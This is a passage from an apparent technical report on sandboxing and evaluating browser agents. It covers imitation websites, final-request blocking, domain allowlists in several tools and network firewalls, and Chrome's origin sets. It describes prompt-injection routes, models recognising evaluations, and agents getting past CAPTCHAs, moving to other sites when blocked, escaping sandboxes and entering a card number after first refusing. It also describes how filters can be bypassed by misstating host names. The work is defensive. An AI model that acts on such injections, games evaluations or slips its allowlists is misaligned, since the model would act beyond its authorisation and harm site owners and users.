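Putting all the imitation sites under one test domain would have been simpler, but their addresses would reveal the test, which invites evaluation awareness. Google's post gives `https://fake-sandbox-sites.web.app/evals/www.youtube.com` as an example of what YouTube's address might look like. The model also wouldn't go to such an address by itself, so the tester would have to include it in the instruction. Google tried this and found that it made the models suspicious.

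The team also uses the imitation web to test defences against prompt injection. According to Mediasat, the team originally chose the attack for each run by adding a parameter to the page's address, but models often noticed the parameter and realised that they were being tested. The team now identifies the attack in a request header, which isn't part of the address, and the server adds the malicious text to the page.

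Studies with other aims name their test sites differently. *AgentTell* (2026), which studies how browsing agents leak information through their behaviour, uses names such as `bank.test` and sets the browser to resolve every `.test` name to the local machine. Like other reserved names, these are safer but somewhat less realistic. *WebPageBench* (2026) gives its imitation sites neutral names so that a model can't recognise a well-known site and rely on memory to use it.

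Memorisation could cause problems for Google too, because an imitation has to be more accurate when its address is familiar to the model. A model that has memorised YouTube's menus and finds different ones at www.youtube.com may make navigation errors that it wouldn't make on the real site, or it may identify the site as fake.

### How the sites are made

Google says agents often notice when a site is static or half-finished, so the imitation sites have to respond to what a visitor does. A person describes what the agent under test should be able to do on a site, and other AI agents build the site. A research agent writes the specification, which for a shop might include product filters, a cart that keeps its contents, coupon codes and a checkout with several steps. A builder agent writes the code, then critic agents open the site in Chrome, test it by clicking and typing, and report problems.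 They check that forms reject invalid input, that the code runs without errors, that pages fit different screen sizes, and that buttons and fields have the labels screen readers use. The builder's fixes sometimes cause new problems, so the critics check again.

Most of these checks show that a site works, which is easier than showing that it resembles the real one. A generated shop could pass them all and still be much tidier than any shop on the web.

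The figures for scale are Google's own claims. Its post mentions thousands of simulated websites in one place and hundreds of interactive pages in another, and it's not clear how the two figures relate. Mediasat also repeats a claim that the system generates more than 1,000 prompt-injection attacks per engineer per day, compared with a few dozen by hand. That number doesn't measure how varied the attacks are or how many work.

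### When only the network separates test from reality

In the fictional shop's checkout test, a simple program can read the host and stop the agent if it leaves staging.shop.example. The same check would be useless in Google's system, where a test site has the same host as the real one and only the network separates the two.

If the sandbox failed to capture a connection and the machine had internet access, the agent would reach the real www.youtube.com. Chrome would presumably accept the real site's certificate too, and the agent would carry on. Google's names match real domains on purpose, so an open connection could affect any run, whereas Irregular had only one invented name that happened to match a real domain. An account invented for the simulation wouldn't work on the real site, which would limit the damage, but many public forms don't require an account.

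An open connection would also be harder to detect. A tester can normally check for one quickly by opening a public website from the test machine, but here an imitation would load whether or not the machine was isolated, so the tester would have to look at who signed the certificate. It would be safer for the sandboxed Chrome to trust only Google's test certificate authority. Chrome would then reject a real site's certificate before sending any form data, and show an error page.

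Infobae's *Qué es la “dimensión espejo” de Google* (2026) reports that Google says the agents it tests this way have no cyber capabilities. That matters because an agent that can only click and type has few ways to attack the sandbox, unlike the OpenAI models that escaped theirs in July. Google's engineers think the same design could work for coding agents, according to Mediasat. Coding agents usually have a command line, so they would need a stronger sandbox, and they could inspect the certificate and discover the imitation.

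### Should an agent learn to doubt a real address?

An agent trained on imitation sites at real addresses could learn that a familiar address and a valid certificate don't prove that a site is real. Some models have already wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated, and such training would give them a better reason to think so. Even a model that never trained on these sites might learn about them, since Google has published the method. This risk is hypothetical, and Google has not reported any such effect.

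The severity of the problem depends on what the training rewards. The danger comes from training that doesn't penalise agents for actions in simulation that would be harmful on real sites. If training penalises an agent for placing an unwanted order in an imitation shop, the agent has no reason to behave worse when it suspects that a shop is fake. An agent that can't tell the difference should treat every site as real, because being careful in a simulation has very little downside.

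This makes the case for real addresses stronger in evaluation than in training. If the model recognises an evaluation, the results may show little about how it ordinarily behaves, and evaluating the model doesn't change it. Training with real addresses could make the model more willing to dismiss real sites as fake, so a developer who does this ought to check for that change.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that could help with part of this question. Its small, deliberately insecure web applications can run at either a local test address or the target organisation's domain name, to measure whether the name alone changes what an agent does. The second version also uses `https` and a different port, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the name. The experiment also measures how a model responds to an address now, not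 what a model would learn from months of training on imitations.

### Copies on the tester's own machines

Researchers were building private test sites long before Google's project. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) gives a short history. WebArena, an influential early set, had realistic applications such as a shop and a forum, each in its own container (a package that runs separately from the others). If an agent orders something there, only a database on the researchers' machine changes. But the applications weren't connected, so researchers couldn't use WebArena to study what happens when an agent moves from one service to another.

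A newer environment called The Zoo links its applications and can reset them all to a known state. Syros and colleagues used it to run an automated search for prompt injection attacks and found 44, three of which crossed from one application to another. Testing each application separately would have missed those three. The shop's agent also moves between services when it follows a link from staging to the live site.

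AI has made such copies much less work to build. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) describes MiniWeb, a set of 65 linked websites. A coding agent wrote each site from a specification, and people reviewed and corrected the results. The process took about a month, with six annotators working eight hours a week. The server logs every request and stores each session's changes separately, so researchers can see exactly what each agent did, and many agents can start from the same state at once. None of this is possible on a live service, where, as Microsoft's *Echoverse* points out, each attempt writes to a real account and nobody can reset it.

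There is some evidence that practice on copies of websites helps agents on live ones, even if the copies are easier or tidier. Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained a small model on MiniWeb, paired it with a planner, and tested it on two benchmarks that use live sites. Its success rate rose by 16 percentage points on one and 20 on the other, though part of the gain may have come from the planner.

Live sites aren't a clean measure of ability either. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that their content changes, which can make a correct answer wrong, and that anti-bot measures interfere with testing. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) says that a failure on a live site mixes the agent's limitations with the site's restrictions. Copies have a further disadvantage for testing scope, because the builder decides in advance which mistakes are possible, and nobody copying the shop would think to include every site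 the real agent might visit.

### Blocking only the last request

A third approach lets the agent use the real site but blocks the request that would complete the task. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food and applying for jobs, across 144 live platforms. For each task, a person first completed the process and identified the request that finalized it. During the agent's run, software in the browser checked for a request with the same address pattern, method and required fields, recorded its contents, and blocked it. All earlier requests reached the site as usual.

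The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed only 33.3 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5 percent, and every model failed the same 68 tasks. These results date from April 2026, so newer models may do better. The scores also partly reflect the sites' defences, since anti-bot checks stopped Sonnet 4.6 in eight of its 26 sampled failures.

The block itself is useful. The results page for TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* scores reaching the final request separately from getting its contents right. According to the ClawBench release notes (2026), the leading agent in May reached the final request in 48.5 percent of runs but got the contents right in only 18.5 percent, apparently on a newer set of 130 tasks. Without the block, roughly three in ten runs could have sent a real company a wrong order or application.

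But the protection is narrow, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They call it a "task-scoped safety envelope" and left out tasks that couldn't be made safe by blocking one request, including some payments and changes to account settings. The block worked in every human run used to check it, but it may be less reliable with agents. The blocking patterns came from the human runs, and an agent may take a different route and send a different request.

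A request may even go to a different site. When GLM-5 couldn't get past Zillow's check for automated visitors, it moved to another rental site, viewit.ca, and began searching there. Zhang and colleagues also mention a Zillow rental application that became a contact message on viewit.ca. A pattern written for Zillow would not have matched that message. The researchers reviewed the other requests that could have changed something, looking closely at 464 with words such as "submit" or "payment", and found none that completed an irreversible action, though a message sent through a contact form might not contain any of those words.

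The design also deliberately allows some effects on real sites. Agents logged in, filled carts and started checkouts. Each had a disposable email address for registering, and in one successful run, Qwen 3.5 created an account on the scheduling site Doodle before it reached the blocked request. Such accounts may remain long after the test. The load from a single run was modest, with a median of 710 requests for Sonnet 4.6 compared with 777 for a person. Eight models doing each task once is tolerable, but training would repeat the tasks many thousands of times, and Zhang and colleagues warn against high-volume traffic.

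The site owners' permission is also missing. The agents were told that they had the user's full authorisation and should not ask for confirmation. Under the scoring rules, they had to attempt any CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out, and failed if they couldn't solve it. This rewards agents for getting past a barrier the owner put up to stop them, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's advice to respect websites' policies.

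Some of the information was also false. On Insurify, an insurance site that serves the United States, Qwen 3.5 gave a New York postal code for a fictional user in Toronto, and the evaluators' AI judge passed the run. The model also reached the quotes page, even though its final request matched the blocking pattern. The page may have advanced without a response from the server, but the case study doesn't explain this.

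The table compares what the designs do to the real site.

| Effect on the real site | Google's imitation sites | Copies at reserved test addresses | Live site, final request blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final order or submitted form | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented if the request matches the expected pattern |
| New accounts | Prevented | Prevented | Let through |
| Saved carts and drafts | Prevented | Prevented | Let through |
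| Server load | None | None | Similar to a human visit, multiplied by the number of runs |
| If the safeguard fails | The agent may act on the live site at the same address | The test address leads nowhere, though links to real sites may work | The order or form goes through |

The shop's developer could combine these methods on a small scale. The sandbox could let the agent reach the real staging.shop.example and answer requests for www.shop.example and www.supplier.example with local copies. If the agent followed the absolute link from staging and ordered a kettle on what looked like the live site, the order would stay on the developer's machine, and the developer could see in the log that the agent had left its scope. The payment frame is harder to replace. A copy of pay.example.net would keep the provider out of the test, but the developer would not learn whether the real payment step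 works, so the provider's test mode is the better choice there.

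## Domain allowlists in browser tools and networks

To test the shop's real checkout, the agent needs internet access to open staging.shop.example and, at the payment step, pay.example.net. The usual way to keep it away from everything else is a domain allowlist, a list of the only hosts it may reach. The developer can enforce the list in the tool that drives the browser or in the network outside it. The browser tool has more information about each request, but a network filter keeps working when the tool fails.

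### What agent-browser checks

agent-browser is an open-source command-line program from Vercel Labs that lets an AI agent open pages, click and type. Its allowlist is off until someone switches it on. According to agent-browser's *Security*, the tool by default puts no restrictions on where the agent goes or what it does there. To limit the agent to the staging site, the developer adds `--allowed-domains "staging.shop.example"` when starting a session.

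agent-browser then checks both the page's address and the requests the page makes. Loading one page can involve dozens of requests for scripts, images, fonts and data, and the tool blocks any that go to an unlisted host. Otherwise, a script on a permitted page could send whatever the agent typed to another company's server without changing the page's address.

Other kinds of connection need separate treatment. A WebSocket stays open so that a page and a server can exchange messages, while an EventSource only carries updates from the server. agent-browser blocks both by replacing the browser functions that open them. It describes this as best effort, because a script could undo the replacement, and recommends not letting the agent run its own scripts on pages. It also disables WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls, because that traffic bypasses the tool's request inspection.

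When agent-browser can't enforce a list, it usually refuses to run. It rejects an empty list, and it rejects any list in Safari, which lacks the necessary controls. It also won't combine a list with the developer's own Chrome profile or a browser that is already open, because pages there may have run before the tool could check them. As a result, an agent with an allowlist also starts without the developer's administrator login to www.shop.example, so a mistake in the list would do less damage to the shop.

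If a developer writes agent-browser's allowlist in the settings file in a project's folder, the tool gives a warning but leaves the browser unrestricted unless the allowlist is also set elsewhere. The tool reads this file automatically but accepts only eleven options from it, mostly about display and output, and the allowlist isn't one of them. This restriction stops a downloaded project from loosening the tool's settings.

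The agent must also be unable to change or remove the list. A session keeps its list after a crash or restart, but closing the session removes it, so an agent with full command-line access could close one session and start another without a list. The developer can prevent this by running agent-browser as a server that the agent can use only through a fixed set of tools. Since October 2026, according to agent-browser's *Changelog* (2026), the agent's tool calls can't override the server's network limits.

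### Matching an address to a rule

A sound check has five steps.

1. Parse the address with a parser that follows the web's URL standard, and take out the host. Refuse the address if parsing fails. This step discards the path and any username in front of an @ sign.
2. Normalise the host. The standard's parser changes capitals to small letters, decodes percent-encoded characters and converts names in other scripts to their ASCII form. The names in the rules need the same treatment.
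3. Split the host at its dots into labels, and compare whole labels from the right. The rule `staging.shop.example` requires all three labels to match and no others to be present. The rule `*.shop.example` requires the last two to be `shop` and `example`.
4. Refuse the address if no rule matches.
5. If the server responds with a redirect, go back to the first step with the new address before the browser requests it.

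The third step prevents a common mistake. The host `notshop.example` ends with "shop.example", and `shop.example.net` begins with it, but neither belongs to the shop. In a modified copy of Browser Use, another tool for web agents, a host passes the wildcard test if it equals `shop.example` or ends with `.shop.example`, where the leading dot excludes `notshop.example`. Glama, a directory of tools for AI models, reproduces the code.

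In both agent-browser and Browser Use, `*.shop.example` also matches plain `shop.example`. This can surprise developers who know wildcards from security certificates, where the same pattern covers only subdomains.

The fifth step matters in the checkout test because "Sign in" redirects from staging to login.example.org. If a tool checked only the address that the agent requested, a permitted page could redirect the browser anywhere. agent-browser applies its list to redirects, and since October 22, 2026, its `open` command has reported an error when a page redirects to a blocked host. Without that error, an agent might continue as if the page had opened normally and misread whatever it finds next.

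agent-browser's patterns contain only host names, so they can't separate test and live versions that share a host, such as those that differ only by port (443 or 8443) or by Bubble's `/version-test/` path. The tool is stricter when it fills a saved login into a page that is already open, comparing the scheme, host and port. For administrators who manage an organisation's browsers, Chrome Enterprise's *Enterprise policy URL pattern format* allows a rule to include the scheme, port and path, although policies that expect an origin don't accept a path.

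### Three allowlists for the checkout test

The table applies three possible allowlists to six addresses, using agent-browser's matching rules. The first five addresses come from the checkout test, and the last is an unrelated site with a similar name.

| Address | `staging.shop.example` | `*.shop.example` | `staging.shop.example` and `pay.example.net` |
|---|---|---|---|
| https://staging.shop.example/checkout | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
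| https://www.shop.example/kettle | Refused | **Allowed** | Refused |
| https://login.example.org/ | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| https://pay.example.net/ | **Refused** | **Refused** | Allowed |
| https://www.supplier.example/ | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| https://notshop.example/ | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The wildcard is convenient to write, but it allows access to production and still blocks the payment provider. The configuration agent-browser recommends for deployed agents has the same form, with a company's domain and a wildcard for its subdomains. That suits an agent meant to work on the live site, but not one that should stay on staging.

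The narrowest rule protects production but breaks the payment step. Agent-browser checks a frame's requests like any others, so the frame from pay.example.net stays empty. An agent told to report faults might then report that the payment form doesn't load, when the only fault is in the allowlist. Until a fix on October 26, 2026, a session with an allowlist could fail altogether on pages that embed frames from other origins, so a developer testing a checkout needs a version that includes the fix.

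The third rule lets the payment step load but blocks signing in. The shop's scope statement permits signing in at login.example.org, so the developer has to add that host too. The list will probably grow, since many sites load scripts and fonts from content delivery networks, which serve files for many customers. According to agent-browser, pages will break if the list omits these hosts. The developer can go through the checkout by hand with the list switched on and add only the hosts that the page needs to work.

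Each domain added to the allowlist permits more than necessary. The scope statement let the browser load images and scripts from other sites for a permitted page without letting the agent visit those sites, but agent-browser uses one list for both. Once pay.example.net is on the list, the agent can also open it in the main window and use it in live mode. Preventing this would require something like Chrome's separate permissions for reading and acting.

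### Playwright MCP, Browser Use and Browserbase

The same list can have different effects in other tools. Playwright MCP lets AI models control browsers through Microsoft's Playwright software, using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its lists contain origins, so they can distinguish two ports on one host. By default, it allows every origin, according to the copy of its instructions on Glama.

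Playwright's *Configuration* describes the lists as a convenience for catching unintended access and "not a security boundary". They don't affect redirects, and someone can deliberately work around them. In the checkout test, a Playwright list containing only staging would not stop a redirect to www.shop.example. A copied site can easily produce that redirect if its settings still contain the live address. For real isolation, Playwright advises developers to rely on permissions in the client, the program that runs the model and passes on its tool calls.

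The open-source library Browser Use has a setting, `allowed_domains`, that restricts navigation. According to Browser Use's *All Parameters*, a plain name matches only that host and only over `https`. The library doesn't accept a wildcard in the last part of a name, because a pattern such as `shop.*` would admit any site registered as "shop" under another ending.

When an allowlist has 100 or more entries, Browser Use switches to a faster lookup that doesn't support patterns, so `*.shop.example` could work in a list of 99 entries and stop working when someone adds one more. The faster lookup also checks each name with and without "www", so `shop.example` would admit the live site at `www.shop.example`. Browser Use also gives its allowed list precedence over its prohibited list, so if a developer allowed `*.shop.example` and prohibited `www.shop.example`, the live site would apparently remain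 reachable. Playwright checks its blocked list first.

Browser Use's hosted service has a similarly named setting, `allowedDomains`, which limits the sites where the service will type a stored password. Browser Use notes that it isn't a navigation or network allowlist. It's still worth using because, if the developer ties the staging password to staging.shop.example, the service won't type it into the live site's login form, even if the agent reaches that site.

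Browserbase, which runs browsers for customers on its own machines, has an experimental allowlist with different matching rules. *Allowed Domains* explains that a plain `example.com` also permits every subdomain, so the shop's developer would have to list staging.shop.example in full. Browserbase checks only the main page's address, not those of frames, images and scripts, so the narrowest rule in the table would let the payment frame load. This is more convenient here than agent-browser's behaviour, but a script on the page could still send data to an unlisted host.

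Published flaws have also let agents bypass browser tools' allowlists. GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) records one in Browser Use, which version 0.1.45 fixed. Between July and November 2026, agent-browser's developers fixed several more in their tool.

### How agents behave with default settings

Domain allowlists are usually optional, so it matters how well agents protect themselves without one. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six open-source harnesses, including two versions of Browser Use, each with seven models. A harness is the software that shows pages to the model and turns the model's decisions into clicks and typing. The roughly 500 tasks involved malicious requests from the user, harmful instructions hidden in a page, or deceptive page design.

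Attacks succeeded in 32.55 percent of cases overall and in about 34 percent with Browser Use. These figures exclude tasks the agent failed for lack of ability, which would otherwise have counted as successful defences. With the same model, GPT-4o, one harness resisted 84 percent of attacks and another 43 percent. Two commercial systems did better, with attack success rates of 15 and 17 percent. None of the seven models was a leading model by November 2026, so current models may resist more of these attacks.

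Most harnesses, including 84 percent of the 68 open-source projects that Wu and colleagues surveyed, use fixed rules to carry out what the model has decided. In the tested harnesses of this kind, this last step stopped none of the attacks that reached it, which is the most relevant result for allowlists. The rules translated each decision into a browser command without checking whether the command was safe.

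An allowlist would add a check at that point. The researchers ran every harness in its recommended default configuration and did not test allowlists, so they can't say how much one would help. It would probably help with only some of the attacks. In one task, the agent was choosing courses on a page that also had a field for a credit card number. It could fill in the field without leaving the site, so an allowlist that permitted the site would not prevent the mistake.

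One of their cases does show the advantage of a fixed rule such as an allowlist, which returns the same result on every attempt. An agent filling in a job application at first refused to enter a credit card number. It then failed to notice that it had already submitted the form and kept retrying. Over the repeated attempts, the model went from treating the field as unsafe to treating it as irrelevant, and finally decided that it was necessary and entered the number.

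### Filtering outside the browser

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, includes a hosted browser. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* explains how to filter the browser's outgoing traffic. The browser runs in a private part of the customer's network with no direct internet connection. Its outgoing traffic must pass through AWS Network Firewall, which forwards connections to listed domains and drops the rest.

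An `https` connection encrypts the page's path, the cookies and anything the agent types, so the firewall can't read them. But the browser normally sends the host name unencrypted at the start, in a field called Server Name Indication. A server that hosts several sites needs this name to choose the right certificate, and the firewall compares it with the allowlist. The browser can't send the name until the firewall lets the connection begin, so AWS warns customers against a stricter default that drops the first packet.

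The firewall can therefore separate staging.shop.example from www.shop.example, even if both sites share a server and an IP address. But it can't separate the shop's basket page from its administration page, a customer's account from an administrator's, or a test payment from a live one, because the details that distinguish them are encrypted. Telling these apart requires a control that examines individual requests, as ceLLMate does inside the browser.

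AWS's firewall can also decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The customer must first make the browser trust the firewall's certificate authority, much as Google did for its imitation websites. The firewall can then apply rules to the contents of a request, but it also handles every password and card number in readable form, which makes it more sensitive.

The names on the list need the same care as in a browser tool. In AWS's format, a leading dot includes subdomains, so `.shop.example` would admit production. AWS's sample list includes `.amazonaws.com`. AWS acknowledges that this entry covers public storage and other services that any of its customers can set up, and recommends private connections to AWS services for tighter control. The sample also includes `.pypi.org`, for installing Python packages. This entry also covers upload.pypi.org, where developers publish packages,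 as Claude Mythos 5 did during Irregular's exercise. Listing `pypi.org` without the dot would exclude the upload host.

### Why the network filter still holds

A browser tool's allowlist works only if the developer switches it on, the tool enforces it correctly, and the agent uses that browser. The firewall depends on none of these because it is the private network's only route to the internet. If agent-browser crashed or started without its list, the browser's connections would still pass through the firewall.

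The same firewall can also cover programs other than the browser, such as AgentCore's Code Interpreter, which runs code that the agent writes. Many agents can send requests without opening a browser. A browser allowlist wouldn't have covered the request that the agent at PocketOS sent directly to Railway, and a network filter would have stopped it only if Railway wasn't on its allowlist.

The firewall relies on the host name that the browser or other program supplies, and AWS warns that software could bypass the filter by misstating the name or connecting directly to an IP address. AWS recommends also filtering DNS lookups and adding IP address rules for the most important blocked destinations. An IP address rule wouldn't suit the shop if its staging and live sites share a server. An ordinary browser that follows a link to www.shop.example supplies the correct name, so the basic filter should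 stop that kind of accident. It would be less reliable against an agent with a command line that was trying to bypass it.

Mistakes in the network's configuration can also leave gaps. If several private networks share one firewall, its domain rules by default cover only traffic from the network in which the firewall runs. Rule changes take effect after a few minutes. AWS provides a short test that tries to open two permitted sites and two forbidden ones, and the shop's developer could run a similar test to confirm that staging loads and www.shop.example doesn't.

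A firewall also gives the agent less information. When agent-browser blocks a request, it returns an error, whereas a connection that the firewall drops may time out, which looks like a broken website. Several agents in earlier cases responded to obstacles by looking for another way through, so it's better for the agent to learn that the address is out of scope.

The developer can get both benefits by using the same list in agent-browser and the firewall. agent-browser has been able to drive AgentCore's browser since April 2026. It can't block anything a hosted browser loads before it connects, but the firewall can. During the test, agent-browser would refuse most stray requests first and return an error. A blocked connection in the firewall's log would therefore be a good reason to stop the run, because it would suggest that agent-browser's list had failed or that some other program had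 made the request.

Both controls apply to the agent's machine, so neither would stop a staging server with live connections from charging a card or emailing a customer. A second egress filter around the staging server could stop the emails by blocking the email service's host, but it couldn't stop a live payment at a provider that uses the same host for test payments.

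## Chrome's origin sets: separate lists for reading and acting

agent-browser's allowlist gives the agent the same rights on every listed host, so if the agent can look at a site, it can also submit forms there. Auto browse, the Chrome agent that Google tests on its synthetic web, has a different design. For each task, Chrome is meant to keep one list of origins that the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. Google calls these lists origin sets and bases them on the same-origin policy, a rule that browsers already apply to web pages.

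### What the same-origin policy protects

Suppose someone has their bank's website open in one tab and an unfamiliar site in another. The same-origin policy stops scripts on the unfamiliar site from reading or changing the bank's page, and from reading the bank's login cookies. The policy also applies to frames, so the fictional shop's own scripts can't read the card number that a customer types into the checkout frame from pay.example.net.

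The policy doesn't restrict an agent, because an agent isn't a script on either page. An agent can carry information between sites, as a person does when copying an account number from one tab to another, but the agent is easier to trick into doing so. Google (2026) explains in its security advice for agent developers that a language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. The model can therefore treat text on a page as an instruction from the user, which makes prompt injection possible.

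*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes how an attacker could use this. A user visits the attacker's page, which displays a bank's page in a frame, and asks the agent for a summary. The attacker's page contains instructions for the agent to include the frame in the summary and enter the result into a form, which then submits automatically. This version works only if the bank lets other sites frame its pages and its cookies work inside the frame. But a malicious advertisement in a frame can also take data from the page around it.

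The greater worry for the shop is a prompt injection that sends the agent out of scope. The team built the staging copy from the live shop's content, which may include reviews by strangers. If a reviewer had written that the test checkout had moved to www.shop.example, an agent that acted on this would place a real order there.

### How Chrome decides what goes on each list

Writing for the Chrome security team, Parker (2025) describes the design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. The planning model proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides which are relevant to the task. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, the user sees the frame but the model doesn't. The agent can send what it has read only to origins where it may act.

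The gating function receives no web content. Before letting the agent open a new origin, Chrome consults a version of the User Alignment Critic, a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. Chrome runs the same check when a page moves to a new origin by itself. Users can share other pages with the agent, but this doesn't let it add further origins without approval.

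An attacker may still be able to influence the decision indirectly, through an origin's name. The critic presumably has to see the name to judge whether the origin is relevant, and anyone can register a name that sounds like a shop's checkout. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Google determines relevance and how well that decision withstands malicious input.

Opening a page can also leak data, because an address can contain private information that the receiving server records. Chrome therefore has a fixed check that restricts addresses the model writes to "known, public URLs".

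Some steps also need the user's confirmation. Chrome asks before the agent opens a sensitive site on its list, such as one for banking or medical records. It also asks before signing in with Google Password Manager, and the model never has direct access to the stored passwords. Before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or ask the user to complete the step. This isn't guaranteed, because Chrome relies partly on models to recognise such actions and a model can miss one.

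Parker explains that the first version Google released tracked only the origins where the agent could act, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected people's tasks before tuning them. The separate list for reading was therefore still a plan in December 2025.

### The checkout test in Chrome

Suppose the shop's developer gives the checkout test to an agent in Chrome, and both lists work as Parker describes.

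The task names staging.shop.example, so the gating function should let the agent read and act there. The check on addresses could still block the agent, because Parker doesn't define a "known" address, and a staging site that no search engine has visited might not qualify. To avoid this, the developer could open the staging page first and share it with the agent.

The kettle page loads images and scripts from other hosts. Those hosts don't need to be on either list, because origin sets limit what the model reads and where it acts, while the browser still shows the user the full page. This is easier to manage than agent-browser's allowlist, where the developer had to add every host the page needed.

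When the agent follows the absolute link to www.shop.example, the critic has to decide whether the live site is relevant. The scope statement forbids opening it, so a critic that receives the whole statement should refuse. A critic that receives only the original one-line instruction has good reason to treat the live site as relevant, since it belongs to the same shop and sells the same kettle. The gating function might reasonably put the site on the read-only list, which would let the agent see the live price but not press "Buy". If the function also let the agent act on the site, the agent could place a real order.

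"Sign in" leads to login.example.org, where the agent has to type, so it needs permission to act on that origin. If the developer has saved the test account's password in Google Password Manager, Chrome prompts for permission before using it.

The agent also needs permission to act in the payment frame, even though it never leaves the staging page. If the gating function left out pay.example.net, the agent might report that the card form was missing even though the developer could see it. After entering the test card, the agent should pause before completing the purchase. A test order looks much like a real one, so the developer may have to approve all five orders that the scope statement allows.

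The manufacturer's page at www.supplier.example is the best candidate for the read-only list. The scope statement excludes it, but if the developer also wanted the agent to check the kettle's description, putting the page on that list would let the agent read the manufacturer's version without being able to send an enquiry through the contact form.

### Test and live accounts at one origin

Chrome can separate the shop's two sites because they have different hosts, but the origin doesn't show which one is production. If the developer left a live payment key on the staging server, the origin of staging.shop.example wouldn't change, so the gating function would have no basis for treating it differently.

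Like Bubble, many services use one origin for several environments. A company that hosts staging and production on Railway manages both from one control panel, so an agent allowed to change a staging service there could also change the production service. Similarly, if the payment provider's control panel were at pay.example.net, an agent allowed to enter a test card there could also refund a real customer.

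Chrome's confirmation step could catch the refund, but only if the developer can tell from the request that the account is in live mode. The critic might also reject the refund as unrelated to testing the checkout. It would be assessing the action, though, and the origin lists would have allowed it.

The same problem limits how well origin sets can protect against prompt injection. A fake review on staging could contain instructions to change the shop's settings on that same site, where the agent already has permission to act. At a discussion of agents held by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, one participant proposed fixed limits on sites as an "outer envelope", with other defences inside it. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) records another participant's objection that a shop could still persuade an agent to choose a slightly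 overpriced product. The reply was that this is less frightening than a shop that can read the user's email. That seems right, but in the staging test, changes within a permitted site are often the ones that matter.

### What Google has added

Auto browse became available to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reports that the feature pauses before completing purchases or posting on social media, as Parker had described.

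In June, Google advised developers who build their own browser agents to restrict them to relevant origins too. The advice covers WebMCP, a way for websites to offer agents tools, such as a product search. Google recommends that agents assume a tool changes something unless its description clearly says otherwise. This is a sensible default, but the website writes the description, and Google warns that a malicious site can hide instructions in it.

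Google has also extended its controls for companies. Berschadski (2026) says in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome Enterprise applies a company's rules against data leaks to agents as well as employees, and that an agent can't access data that its user isn't authorised to see. But the developer who administers the live shop is authorised to change it, so these controls wouldn't keep the agent on staging. Chrome's history also marks pages that the agent opened in the background, which could help the developer work out who placed an unexpected order. Berschadski repeats that Chrome limits agents to relevant origins but doesn't mention separate lists for reading and acting, so it's unclear from his post whether Google has gone beyond the first version.

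Two administrator settings may be the most useful addition for the shop. Google's help page *Gemini in Chrome* lists `GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs` and `GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs` among the policies that control auto browse. Judging by the names, an administrator could use the second to stop the agent from acting at www.shop.example, even if the gating function classed the site as relevant. According to the page, auto browse isn't currently available to managed users, but Berschadski describes employees using it, so an administrator would need to check whether the settings have any effect yet.

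Nunzio Fiore, who runs an Italian company that sells software for managing agents, told Cyber Security 360 in *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa* that the danger comes from legitimate agents whose limits nobody has written down. He described such an agent as a tool that was authorised to read and has learned to write. Fiore has a commercial interest in this view, but he describes the problem that a separate list for reading is meant to prevent.

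In November 2026 Google's engineers proposed adding permissions for agents to WebDriver BiDi, a protocol that programs use to automate browsers. Developers currently have to write most of their agents' limits themselves. Under the proposal, an agent would start with restricted permissions and request more, and the user could withdraw them during a task. TecnoAndroid's *Chrome studia permessi per agenti AI* explains that permission to visit a site would be separate from permission to click or type there. The browser would enforce both even when the agent believed it had authorisation, as Claude Opus 4.7 often claimed in Anthropic's interviews.

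In one of the proposal's examples, which is close to the checkout test, the user lets an agent browse a shop but blocks an external payment site. That suits an agent comparing prices but would make the shop's payment test impossible. Infobae's *Google prepara nuevas restricciones para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026) points out that the browser might not distinguish a "continue" button from one that deletes information. The work is at the prototype stage, and Google hasn't committed to releasing it.

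### Seven browsers, with different rules

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browser agents at the University of Washington. They built small test websites on two domains and asked each agent to summarise pages, read frames and other tabs, and enter text. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser with and without Agent Mode, which lets the agent act on pages.

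| Agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, through auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
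| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

The agents that couldn't read frames from another origin couldn't read frames from the same origin either, so they were stricter than the same-origin policy in this respect. Firefox's agent was the most conservative. It received only the text of the main page, in a prompt the user could see, after the user clicked a button to request a summary. This makes it hard to attack other sites through the agent, but the agent can't do very much.

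The tests couldn't always distinguish an agent that lacked access from one whose model refused to use it. The difference matters because an attacker may be able to overcome a model's refusal through prompting. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included frames in its summaries during early tests but not during the main tests, which suggests that it still had access and the model's behaviour had changed.

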